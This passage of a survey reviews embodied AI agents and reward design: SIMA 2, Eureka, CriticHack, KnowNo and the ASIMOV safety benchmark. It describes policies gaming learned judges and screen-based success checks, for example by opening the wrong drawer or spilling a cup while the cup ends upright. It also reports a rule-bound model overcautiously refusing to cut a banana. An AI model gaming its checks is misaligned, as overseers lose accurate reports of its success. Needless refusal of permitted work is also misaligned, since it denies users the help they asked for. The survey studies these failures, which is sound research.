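These selected examples, given without success rates, show that the agent can interpret an unusual command sensibly and act on it, but not how often it does. A single trip to a red house could be luck, since the agent might have gone there anyway. A better test would run many trials on the same street, with a house "colored like a ripe banana" as the alternative.

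### Results against SIMA 1 and people

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives overall success rates of 65 per cent for SIMA 2, 31 per cent for SIMA 1 and 71 per cent for people. According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the tests were much harder than the earlier ones, so SIMA 1's score can't be compared with its 2024 results.

The human players knew the games, but they faced the same time limits as the agents, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. They also had network delays and sometimes weren't paying attention when a task began. The SIMA Team also tested people without the time limits, and they did better. SIMA 2 therefore came close to the human score partly because the time limits favored the agent.

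The agent came closest to human performance in interacting with things and managing objects, and was further behind in gathering resources and in combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, or else chase the deer, so an agent may understand the instruction "hunt a deer" and still fail to carry it out.

The improvement over SIMA 1 can't be credited to language pretraining alone, because SIMA 2 also had a new visual system, bridge data and reinforcement learning. Ordinary Gemini models, which had no training on gameplay, rarely completed tasks in the games, though they could surely have explained what an axe is for. The team tested them on the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, after considerable work on the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2 per cent of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro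 in 7.0 per cent.

### Two games it had never played

The team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training. ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, has been available only since June 2024, so Gemini probably learned little about it from the web. By contrast, people have written a great deal about Minecraft. For that game, the team used 50 kinds of task from MineDojo, a set of tests that includes harvesting resources, making tools and fighting monsters.

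SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 succeeded at least some of the time on 26. This is consistent with Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft influencing the agent's actions. But the team suspects that SIMA 1 also had trouble with Minecraft's blocky appearance, so better vision may account for part of the gain. In ASKA, for example, SIMA 1 struggled to find a campfire, although it had encountered campfires in other games. SIMA 2 spotted a possible campfire in the distance and went to check.

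To see how hard these tasks were, the team tested people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19 per cent of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that its agent is approaching the level of a human newcomer, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agents more often searched in the wrong places. People also learned so quickly that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as newcomers.

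### How much of Gemini remained

Physical Intelligence suspected that robot training had damaged π0's backbone, but the evidence was indirect. The SIMA Team tested its model's knowledge directly, with written questions in three fields. The table shows the change in each score as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
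|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had scored 80 on the mathematics test, for example, SIMA 2 would have scored about 68. The team calls the losses minor, which seems generous given that the final model lost nearly a fifth of its science score. The team also says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. The mathematics score did recover somewhat after that training, but the loss in code doubled. Still, SIMA 2 kept most of the original model's ability, whereas the paper cites other work in which training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

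Mixing ordinary data into the training is a likely reason that the model can still work through equations and chemistry in writing, although the paper doesn't compare SIMA 2 with a version trained without that data. These tests show that this knowledge wasn't erased, but not whether the agent uses what it knows when it acts, for example to walk to the right house.

### A short memory

SIMA 2 has to respond quickly, so it can use only a limited amount of recent history. The SIMA Team lists this as a weakness, along with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning, checking whether a goal has been achieved, precise control and understanding complex scenes.

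The team tried to get around SIMA 2's short memory by adding a second model. Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, sends SIMA 2 an instruction and writes a summary for its own later use. In one demonstration, the user says "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". SIMA 2 alone is poorly suited to a lasting rule like this because it usually responds to the latest instruction. With Gemini Pro's help, it moved backwards when told to go forward and stayed on the ground when told to jump. The arrangement also brings back the hand-off between models, since Gemini Pro must put whatever matters into its instructions.

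In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still present SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's current agent of this kind. They also announce a research partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people have played together for more than 20 years. The research will start in an offline copy of the game. Its aims include memory that extends far beyond what today's models can take in at once, and planning over weeks, months or even years.

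Agents using a different approach have completed a much longer task. In October 2026, four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by defeating its final monster, the Ender Dragon. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that they took about 27 hours and died 605 times. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters through a software library called Mineflayer, which also gave them structured information about the world. They didn't look at the screen or press keys. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* adds that the game was set to easy and that the researchers documented only one run. The result suggests that a general model can pursue a goal for more than a day when software handles perception and movement. It can't be compared directly with the 7.0 per cent that Gemini Pro scored using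 the keyboard, because the interface was different and Argon is a much newer model.

### When a message on the screen counts as success

SIMA 2's automatic tests in commercial games rely on what is on the screen and which keys the agent presses. If the command is to open a certain menu, for example, a program looks for that menu's title. A reward based on the same evidence makes the same errors, and agents trained on it with reinforcement learning tend to learn to exploit them.

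An agent could pass some of these tests without understanding the instructions. Suppose a game has eight menus, and the agent opens each one for half a second, whatever the command. If a test counts the first appearance of the correct menu title as success, the agent will pass on all eight commands, taking at most four seconds for each.

The SIMA Team therefore made its tests stricter. For many tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds to count as success, so an agent that flicks through the menus would score zero. The team reasons that an agent that pauses at the right moment probably meant to get there. Some tests also limit how many actions the agent may take after completing the task, to check whether it recognises that it has finished. SayCan's robot often failed to do this.

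Stopping also matters because users give one command after another. An agent that keeps swinging its axe after it has collected enough wood isn't ready for the next instruction. In the sequential tests, the agent receives each instruction only after completing the previous one, and it has to complete them all. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each instruction, it will complete a sequence of five about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

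None of this detects harm done along the way. If a user says "collect wood" and the agent takes it from the wall of the user's own house, the agent passes as long as the game displays the usual message, even if it does nothing to repair the hole. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump illustrates this kind of literal compliance. The SIMA Team doesn't report any such case, but a test that only checks for messages would not reveal one.

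The results from human raters are somewhat reassuring. SIMA 2's success rate was about double SIMA 1's with both kinds of marking. If reinforcement learning had mainly taught SIMA 2 to produce the right messages, its lead should have been smaller when people watched the videos. However, the raters were judging whether the agent completed the task, so they may not have penalised every kind of damage.

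### Gemini sets the tasks and scores them

Writing a verification function for every task takes a lot of work, and many tasks leave no clear sign on the screen. For new games, the SIMA Team tried a method that needs neither these functions nor further human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model receives the current state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
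3. Another Gemini model receives the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, according to a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The first model can use the scores to set more tasks that practise weak skills.

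The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it averaged above 50 on every task, and its overall average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

But the scores that show this improvement come from the same Gemini-based model that provided the rewards. The team had checked that model only indirectly, by adjusting the wording of the rubric before using it until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of recordings in what the paper calls a small dataset. Google DeepMind says the agent can then improve without human intervention, which also means that nobody has to check the individual scores.

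Small errors in scoring could matter most when a skill is new. Suppose the scorer passes every real success and 5 per cent of failures. If the agent succeeds in 10 of its first 100 attempts, the scorer will pass those 10 and about 4.5 of the 90 failures, so 31 per cent of the passed attempts will be failures. Once the agent succeeds 80 times out of 100, the proportion falls to about 1 per cent. If the scorer's early mistakes are random, they will probably do little harm. But if it often passes an agent that merely stands near the campfire, training may teach the agent to stand there, and its success rate will appear to rise.

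The errors could also affect which tasks the agent practises. If the scorer overrates a skill, the model that sets the tasks might assign it less often because the agent already appears good at it.

The best evidence that the agent learned real skills is its progress in ASKA. The team ran the full cycle in that game, with Gemini choosing the tasks, and then a person instructed the resulting agent to work through the steps that lead to a first villager. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. A lenient scorer can't explain this, because players only get a shelter by gathering the materials and building it. The agent also had to follow instructions from a person rather than from the task-setting model.

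The team repeated the experiment in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. SIMA 2 practised in cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it in natural landscapes. Scores often rose by 25 points or more on the practice tasks, and rose on most of the new tasks too. This evidence is weaker because one model generated the world, another scored the attempts, and there were no game rules to check the scores against. Human ratings of a random sample of attempts from each round would show whether the model's scores still matched people's judgements as the agent's behaviour changed.

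## Eureka and Language to Rewards: a language model writes the reward

SIMA 2 improved through practice, using scores that a Gemini model gave its attempts. A language model can also write the scoring rule in advance, as a short program, and leave a separate algorithm to find movements that score well. This makes good use of a model like GPT-4, which can describe how a dog looks when it sits but is poor at choosing the forces for a robot dog's twelve joints. However, the robot benefits only from the knowledge that the program expresses.

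### Language to Rewards

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built such a system for two simulated robots, a four-legged robot and an arm with a humanlike hand. GPT-4 first expands the user's command into a description of the motion by filling in a template. It then follows a second prompt to turn that description into code that sets targets and weights for reward terms the engineers wrote beforehand. An optimiser then tries out movements in a simulator, sends the robot the first step of the best sequence, and searches again from the robot's new position. None of this requires training, so the user can watch the result at once and ask for changes.

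The reward is a sum of penalties:

R = −Σᵢ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the gap between some quantity and its target, nᵢ converts the gap to a non-negative size, and wᵢ is a weight. If the robot's body is 0.4 metres high, the target is 0.6 and the weight is 5, that term contributes −5 × 0.2 = −1. The optimiser reduces the total weighted gap, so it may increase one gap to close another.

Language to Rewards tested its system on 17 tasks, with ten rewards for each task and 50 trials of each reward, and reports that it reliably handled 90 per cent of them. A rival method, in which GPT-4 wrote programs that called ready-made movements, handled 50 per cent. It did well when a ready-made movement fitted the task, as in touching an object, but couldn't produce new movements. GPT-4 also had to interpret some commands. Given "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun", it had to work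 out that the robot should face east before it could set a target.

When the researchers removed the written description, GPT-4's code for the drawer-opening task often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The code specified the right goal, but the optimiser presumably received no reward for getting closer to it. This kind of omission is easy to notice because the drawer stays shut.

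The team found another omission when it moved to a real arm. The optimiser's movements were too fast and intricate for the hardware, so the engineers added a reward term for steadiness. Yu and colleagues also concede that some requests, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words, and that a fixed list of reward terms limits what the code can express.

### Eureka: testing rewards by training on them

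Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did away with the template and the ready-made terms. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what a reward can measure. The system then works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A test written by people scores the policies, for example by how often they succeed.
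4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its policy's test scores and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It uses these to write 16 new versions.

Each run lasts five rounds and so produces 80 reward functions, and the team did five runs per task. The record in step 4 is useful because a single score doesn't show what went wrong. If one part of the reward stays constant throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the test scores, average performance on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

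Eureka's reward functions matched or beat those written by the experts who had designed the tasks on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The paper's abstract says Eureka outperformed human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, which is 24 of 29, so that figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52 per cent, even though the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards. An adapted version of Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on harder ones. A simulated hand trained in two stages with Eureka's rewards also learned to spin a pen.

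These results are impressive, but people wrote the test in step 3. The experiments show that GPT-4 is good at finding a reward that leads to a high score on a given test, not that it can tell whether the test measures what someone wanted. If the test leaves out something important, a reward function that also leaves it out may have an advantage over the other 79.

### A cup that arrives upright

A sensible reading of a command can get lost when a model turns it into code. Suppose someone tells a robot to "carry the cup to the table without spilling". The language model understands that the drink should stay in the cup, and writes a reward of 10 for arriving, minus 0.1 for each step, minus a penalty if the cup is tilted at the end. Two paths then score as follows:

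| Path | Arrival | Steps | Final tilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 20 steps | 10 | −2.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Fast, 12 steps, spills the drink and rights the cup | 10 | −1.2 | 0 | 8.8 |

Because the reward program checks the cup only once, reinforcement learning favours the spill. The language model could have explained why spilling is wrong, but the policy learns from the program.

Penalizing tilt at every step would help. If the fast path tilts the cup for four steps, a penalty of more than 0.2 per tilted step makes the careful path better. But a penalty can be too large. If the unavoidable wobble of carrying a cup is penalized 0.6 per step, the careful path earns 10 − 2 − 12 = −4. A robot that stands still for 20 steps loses only 2, so it learns to leave the cup where it is.

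In a similar case from Eureka's experiments, the task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized falling, wasting energy and straining the joints. Nothing in it was specific to running, and the humanoid learned to move forward in squat jumps.

A person then told GPT-4 that the behaviour looked like a squat jump and should look like running. GPT-4 proposed a reward for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. These changes evidently drew on information about how people run that GPT-4 hadn't used the first time. The penalty wasn't quite right, because runners have both feet off the ground for part of each stride. After further feedback, the resulting gait was slightly slower than that of the best automatic reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

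### DrEureka and the safety instruction

A reward can also omit things that matter only outside the simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Eureka for real robots and tested whether GPT-4 would write a better reward if the prompt included a safety instruction. The prompt without it asked for a reward that would make a small four-legged robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The safety instruction added that the policy would control a real robot, so it should be steady, keep the body level and about 0.34 metres high, move the legs smoothly and stay away from the joints' limits.

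| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without it | 1.83 | 0.0 |

The robot trained without the instruction ran faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second compared with 1.70 for the robot trained with it, but couldn't walk in the real world. Eureka's test would still have selected the faster robot, because it scores each moment by exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25), where v is the speed in metres per second. This gives about 0.89 for the faster robot and 0.70 for the slower one.

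The two reward functions show what the instruction changed. Even without it, GPT-4 included penalties for jerky movements and for rotation, but subtracted them from the reward for speed. With the instruction, it multiplied five terms together:

reward = speed × height × level body × joint limits × smoothness

Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, a robot can't make up for bad posture by running faster. The term for a level body is exp(−5e), where e measures the tilt. A lean of about 17 degrees makes e equal to 0.3 and removes 78 per cent of the reward, whatever the speed. If any joint goes past its limit, the whole reward is zero.

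This is good evidence that a language model can turn a stated concern into a workable reward, but weaker evidence that it will identify the concern on its own, because people supplied most of the details, including the height. The prompt for another task, balancing on a yoga ball, included a warning that fast or jittery movements might burn out the motors, and even a suggested weight for motor effort. "Safety" here mostly means that the robot stays upright and doesn't damage itself.

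The full system also uses GPT-4 to choose how much to vary friction, weight and other physical properties during training. With that addition, the robot averaged 1.66 metres per second on the real track, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed set-up. In the laboratory, another policy kept the robot on a real yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds.

### A picture as the test

Some goals are hard to write as code but easy to recognise. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a pretrained model as the reward function itself. Their model, CLIP, turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, s and g, which point in similar directions if the sentence describes the picture. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

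R = (g · s) / (|g| |s|)

For the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", the simulated robot earns a higher reward the more closely its picture matches the description. It learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, succeeding at each in 100 per cent of trials. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of trials, but never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

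CLIP's scores also depended on things unrelated to kneeling. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the robot succeeded in 36 per cent of trials. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and also using a better camera angle raised it to 100. With three smaller versions of CLIP, the robot never succeeded. One of the researchers rated the videos, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to remove many of these failures, but warned that a short description may still leave out part of what someone wants. They called for independent monitoring of the trained agents.

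Newer models still make serious mistakes as judges. *RoboReward* (2026) describes tests of Google's planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. When a robot told to pull out a drawer failed to grasp the handle, the model gave it 5 out of 5. When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave it 2. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can change the judge's verdict on the same movement.

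*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case of a policy exploiting such errors. A VLM monitored a robot trying to assemble a nut and gave a reward whenever it judged the task complete, which was often too early. The VLM's scores rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The paper proposes using demonstrations to improve the VLM's prompt.

### Opening the wrong drawer

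That failure is easy to detect by checking whether the nut is in place. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) described one that is harder to notice. They trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot has done what the instruction asked. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome, and a trial counts as "wrong drawer" only if the middle one stayed shut.

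| Reward | Simulator: middle drawer | Simulator: wrong drawer | Real arm: middle drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Training with the reward model Robometer made the robot better at the task, but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed this problem. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect.

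Robometer also looked accurate by the usual measure, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, which was 85 per cent. But most failures were fumbles in which little happened, and those are easy to mark down. Between a success and a wrong drawer, the chance was only 54 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Wrong drawers made up about 17 per cent of the failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure:

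0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

(The 0.91 for fumbles follows from the other numbers.)

The wrong drawer became more common because it scored well above the fumbles that it replaced. This kind of training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, and in the ideal case it multiplies the probability of each outcome x by a factor that depends on its reward:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x) / β)

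Here r is the reward, and a smaller β allows a larger change. Suppose that the middle drawer scores 0.8, the wrong drawer 0.75 and a fumble 0.2, that their starting probabilities are 17, 14 and 69 per cent, and that β is 0.5. The new probabilities are about 34, 25 and 41 per cent. Because the judge scores the wrong drawer almost as high as the middle one, the wrong drawer also becomes almost twice as common. If the judge gave the wrong drawer 0.2 instead, its probability would fall to 10 per cent.

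An engineer can therefore check for the problem before training by seeing whether any wrong outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would cause a policy to stack the wrong block more often. The rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

Their fix is a program that redraws the frames before Robometer scores an attempt, putting every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place. The robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. In the simulator, this raised success to 31.3 per cent, with a wrong-drawer rate of 16.0 per cent, about the same as training on the simulator's record.

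The repair works only if the instruction names the right objects, and "tidy up" does not. It could also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the drawer, the redrawn frames will show the glass still standing.

The team built these policies for a single task, so it could repeat each training run several times. It is unknown whether a general VLA would be as vulnerable. A pretrained backbone might help it tell the drawers apart, but in the LIBERO tests, VLAs often reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the command. A judge that gives credit for the wrong object would strengthen that habit.

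### What a second look can catch

For some faults, it works well to have the language model inspect the result and rewrite the reward, as Eureka does. In an example from the Eureka paper, two hands had to bring a kettle and a bucket together, and an expert's reward led to success in 11 per cent of trials. The feedback showed that success stayed near zero and that one part of the reward was tiny. GPT-4 rescaled the parts, and success rose to 91 per cent.

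The spilled cup would be harder to catch this way. Eureka's feedback consists of the test scores, the length of each attempt and the parts of the reward function. If the model leaves spilling out of the reward, the feedback will probably leave it out too. The feedback would show that the cup arrives, its final tilt is zero and the number of steps has fallen from 20 to 12, all of which looks like progress. The squat jump shows the same weakness, since a person watching the humanoid had to point it out.

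A VLM with access to the video could do better if the frames include the spill or the puddle afterwards. But it shouldn't be the model that supplied the reward. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, training on Robometer's scores raised the policy's average score from Robometer by 0.137, while training on the simulator's record raised it by only 0.062. Robometer would therefore have scored the first policy higher, even though that policy opened the wrong drawer more often.

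An inspector is more useful if it has information that the reward lacked, such as the positions of all the objects before and after the task, or the angle of the cup throughout. A simulator can provide both, but in a real kitchen the inspector would need cameras that can see the table and the floor. Someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Most people would object to a puddle, but a squat jump is a fault only if the user cares how the robot moves. For complex tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues suggest a model that can discuss the task with the user while specifying the reward.

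## KnowNo and ASIMOV: asking, refusing and avoiding unstated harm

A robot that can talk to its user can settle some questions before it moves. Suppose two bowls stand on a counter and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave". The command doesn't specify which bowl, assumes that the bowl will fit, and leaves unstated that the robot shouldn't damage the microwave, which a metal bowl could do. Putting in either bowl would satisfy the literal command, but a helpful person would ask which one, point out if neither fits, and keep metal out of the microwave without being told.

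### KnowNo: deciding when to ask

The two bowls come from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, which introduces KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". It adds questions to language-model planners like SayCan's:

1. A language model receives the command, a text description of the scene and some worked examples. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and a program adds E, "an option not listed here".
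2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. The program discards every option with a probability below a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user.

Using letters keeps the length and wording of a step from distorting its probability, as could happen in SayCan.

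The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. The researchers first collect example scenarios and mark the right option in each. Say that there are nine, and that the model gave the right options these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The researchers want the right option to survive in at least 80 per cent of new scenarios, so they allow an error rate ε of 0.2. They give each example a score of 1 minus its probability, sort the N scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position

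k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8

The brackets mean "round up". The eighth score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

This works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the other nine. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and in those cases the right option survives. In general,

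P(the right option remains) ≥ 1 − ε

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a poor model, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot would have asked in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2.

Ren and colleagues used 400 example scenarios and a slightly stricter threshold to be 99 per cent confident of reaching the promised rate with that particular set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its least confident step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

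The guarantee has four main assumptions. New scenarios must be statistically similar to the examples used to set the threshold, so the guarantee does not cover a threshold set in an office kitchen and then used in a nursery. The text description must include the relevant objects, the user must answer correctly, and the arm must be able to carry out the chosen step.

The team tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a target. They tuned that method to produce correct plans about as often as KnowNo. The table gives percentages of trials.

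| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85) | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75) | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting food, no questions | 41 | 38 | 0 |

In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than the 85 per cent target because the arm failed to carry out about one in eight of the right plans, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures. The help rates are high partly because the team deliberately made the commands ambiguous. In the sorting test, for example, the simulated user had strong opinions about food, and the prompt revealed only some of them.

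The guarantee also treats all errors alike. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.90, every other option is excluded and the robot microwaves the bowl without asking. That counts as one failure, the same as when the user finds the right option missing from the list and stops the robot. An engineer who wants to prevent fires more reliably than misplaced blocks would need a stricter rule for dangerous actions.

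### Planners that seldom decline

KnowNo's program forces the robot to ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested whether vision-language planners would hold back on their own. They used 1,250 images from robotics datasets to generate 6,069 commands that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. Some named a missing object ("Give me the rubber duck") or depended on unknown tastes ("Hand me my favorite drink"). Others were impossible, such as one to put a keyboard inside a cup.

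The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0 per cent of cases, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, in 9.2 per cent. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the predecessor of ER 2, did so in 16.5 per cent. On average, the models declined or asked in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object was missing but in only 2.6 per cent when several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4's most common error was to pick one of the possible targets arbitrarily. More reasoning made it decline or ask less often, perhaps because it had more opportunity to devise a workaround.

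A user might not mind some of these "errors". If someone asks for "the wooden block" and there are several, picking one is often fine. Yeke and colleagues also count a plan to search for a missing object as a failure, though a person would probably look in the cupboard before giving up. Whether a robot should ask depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, and picking the wrong block does far less than putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

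On a sample of 1,000 commands, ER 1.6 abstained in 18.2 per cent of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 93.6 per cent when the prompt permitted abstention and included examples. The model could therefore recognise most of these problems, but with the ordinary prompt it usually planned an action anyway. However, every command in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

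A robot that navigates by instruction may be told to find an object that isn't there. According to *VLN-NF* (2026), it can then search indefinitely or settle for a similar object, but adding a "not found" action to fix this can make it give up too soon.

### ASIMOV: judging danger in words

The wording of a command sometimes reveals ambiguity but often doesn't reveal a danger. For example, "Bring me the glass" doesn't mention keeping the glass upright. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models know about such unstated dangers. The benchmark is named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots obey three laws.

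ASIMOV's scenarios come from several sources. For one part, a Gemini model proposed adding something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table, to ordinary pictures from robot and head-mounted cameras. An image generator added the objects, and Gemini wrote good and bad instructions for the new scenes. Another part turns injury reports from American hospitals into short stories, such as one about a man slicing carrots without a guard. A third is based on ethical dilemmas and science fiction.

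In most of the tests, the model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each agreed in about 90 per cent of the injury cases. Gemini's rate across the whole benchmark was 83.6 per cent. A written list of rules, or "constitution", often helped. Six rules that Gemini had derived from images raised its score on the injury cases to 94.7 per cent, but Asimov's three laws lowered it to 87.6.

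Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items.

One dilemma is the literal genie problem. An AI has to make as many paper clips as possible, and the model chooses whether it should take over the world's economy or use a reasonable amount of resources. The right choice shows that the model understands what the user probably meant, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about what a machine would do.

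Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) moved somewhat closer to action with ASIMOV-2.0, which they describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used newer injury stories, videos of accidents made by a video generator, and images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For example, the prompt might say that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg and ask the model to point to objects it may pick up. The main results, for models available in September 2025, were:

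| Task | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scene | Multiple choice | 92.3% right, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | Multiple choice | 74% right for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury on video | A time | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
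| Point to objects that suit the robot's limits | Points on an image | At least one violation in 38.6% of cases for the best model, 75% for the worst |

The models did best when risks were described in text. When they had to recognise risks in videos instead, accuracy fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Even the pointing task tests only judgment, since no robot arm moves to the chosen object. Newer models may score higher. After Jindal and colleagues trained a version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 more examples, it broke the robot's limits less often than any of the other models.

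### Impossible commands and moving arms

Most vision-language-action models, like the standard RT-2, can't reply in words, so they can refuse a command only by staying still or backing away. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight such models in LIBERO's simulated scenes. They altered ordinary commands to contradict themselves, name a missing object, describe the scene wrongly or ask for something physically impossible. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each of six models completed the scene's original task. The last column covers trials in which a model failed under the altered command but had succeeded under the normal one. It shows how far the robot's hand still moved towards the original object, as a percentage of its approach in the successful trial.

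| Model | Normal command | Altered command | Approach in failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 64.0 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 |

OpenVLA completed the fewest tasks after an altered command, but many of its failures look like fumbles rather than refusals, because the robot's hand usually went most of the way to the object. Hou and colleagues call this "failed persistence". In the failed trials, OpenVLA's movements were only 37 per cent weaker than normal, the largest reduction among the eight models.

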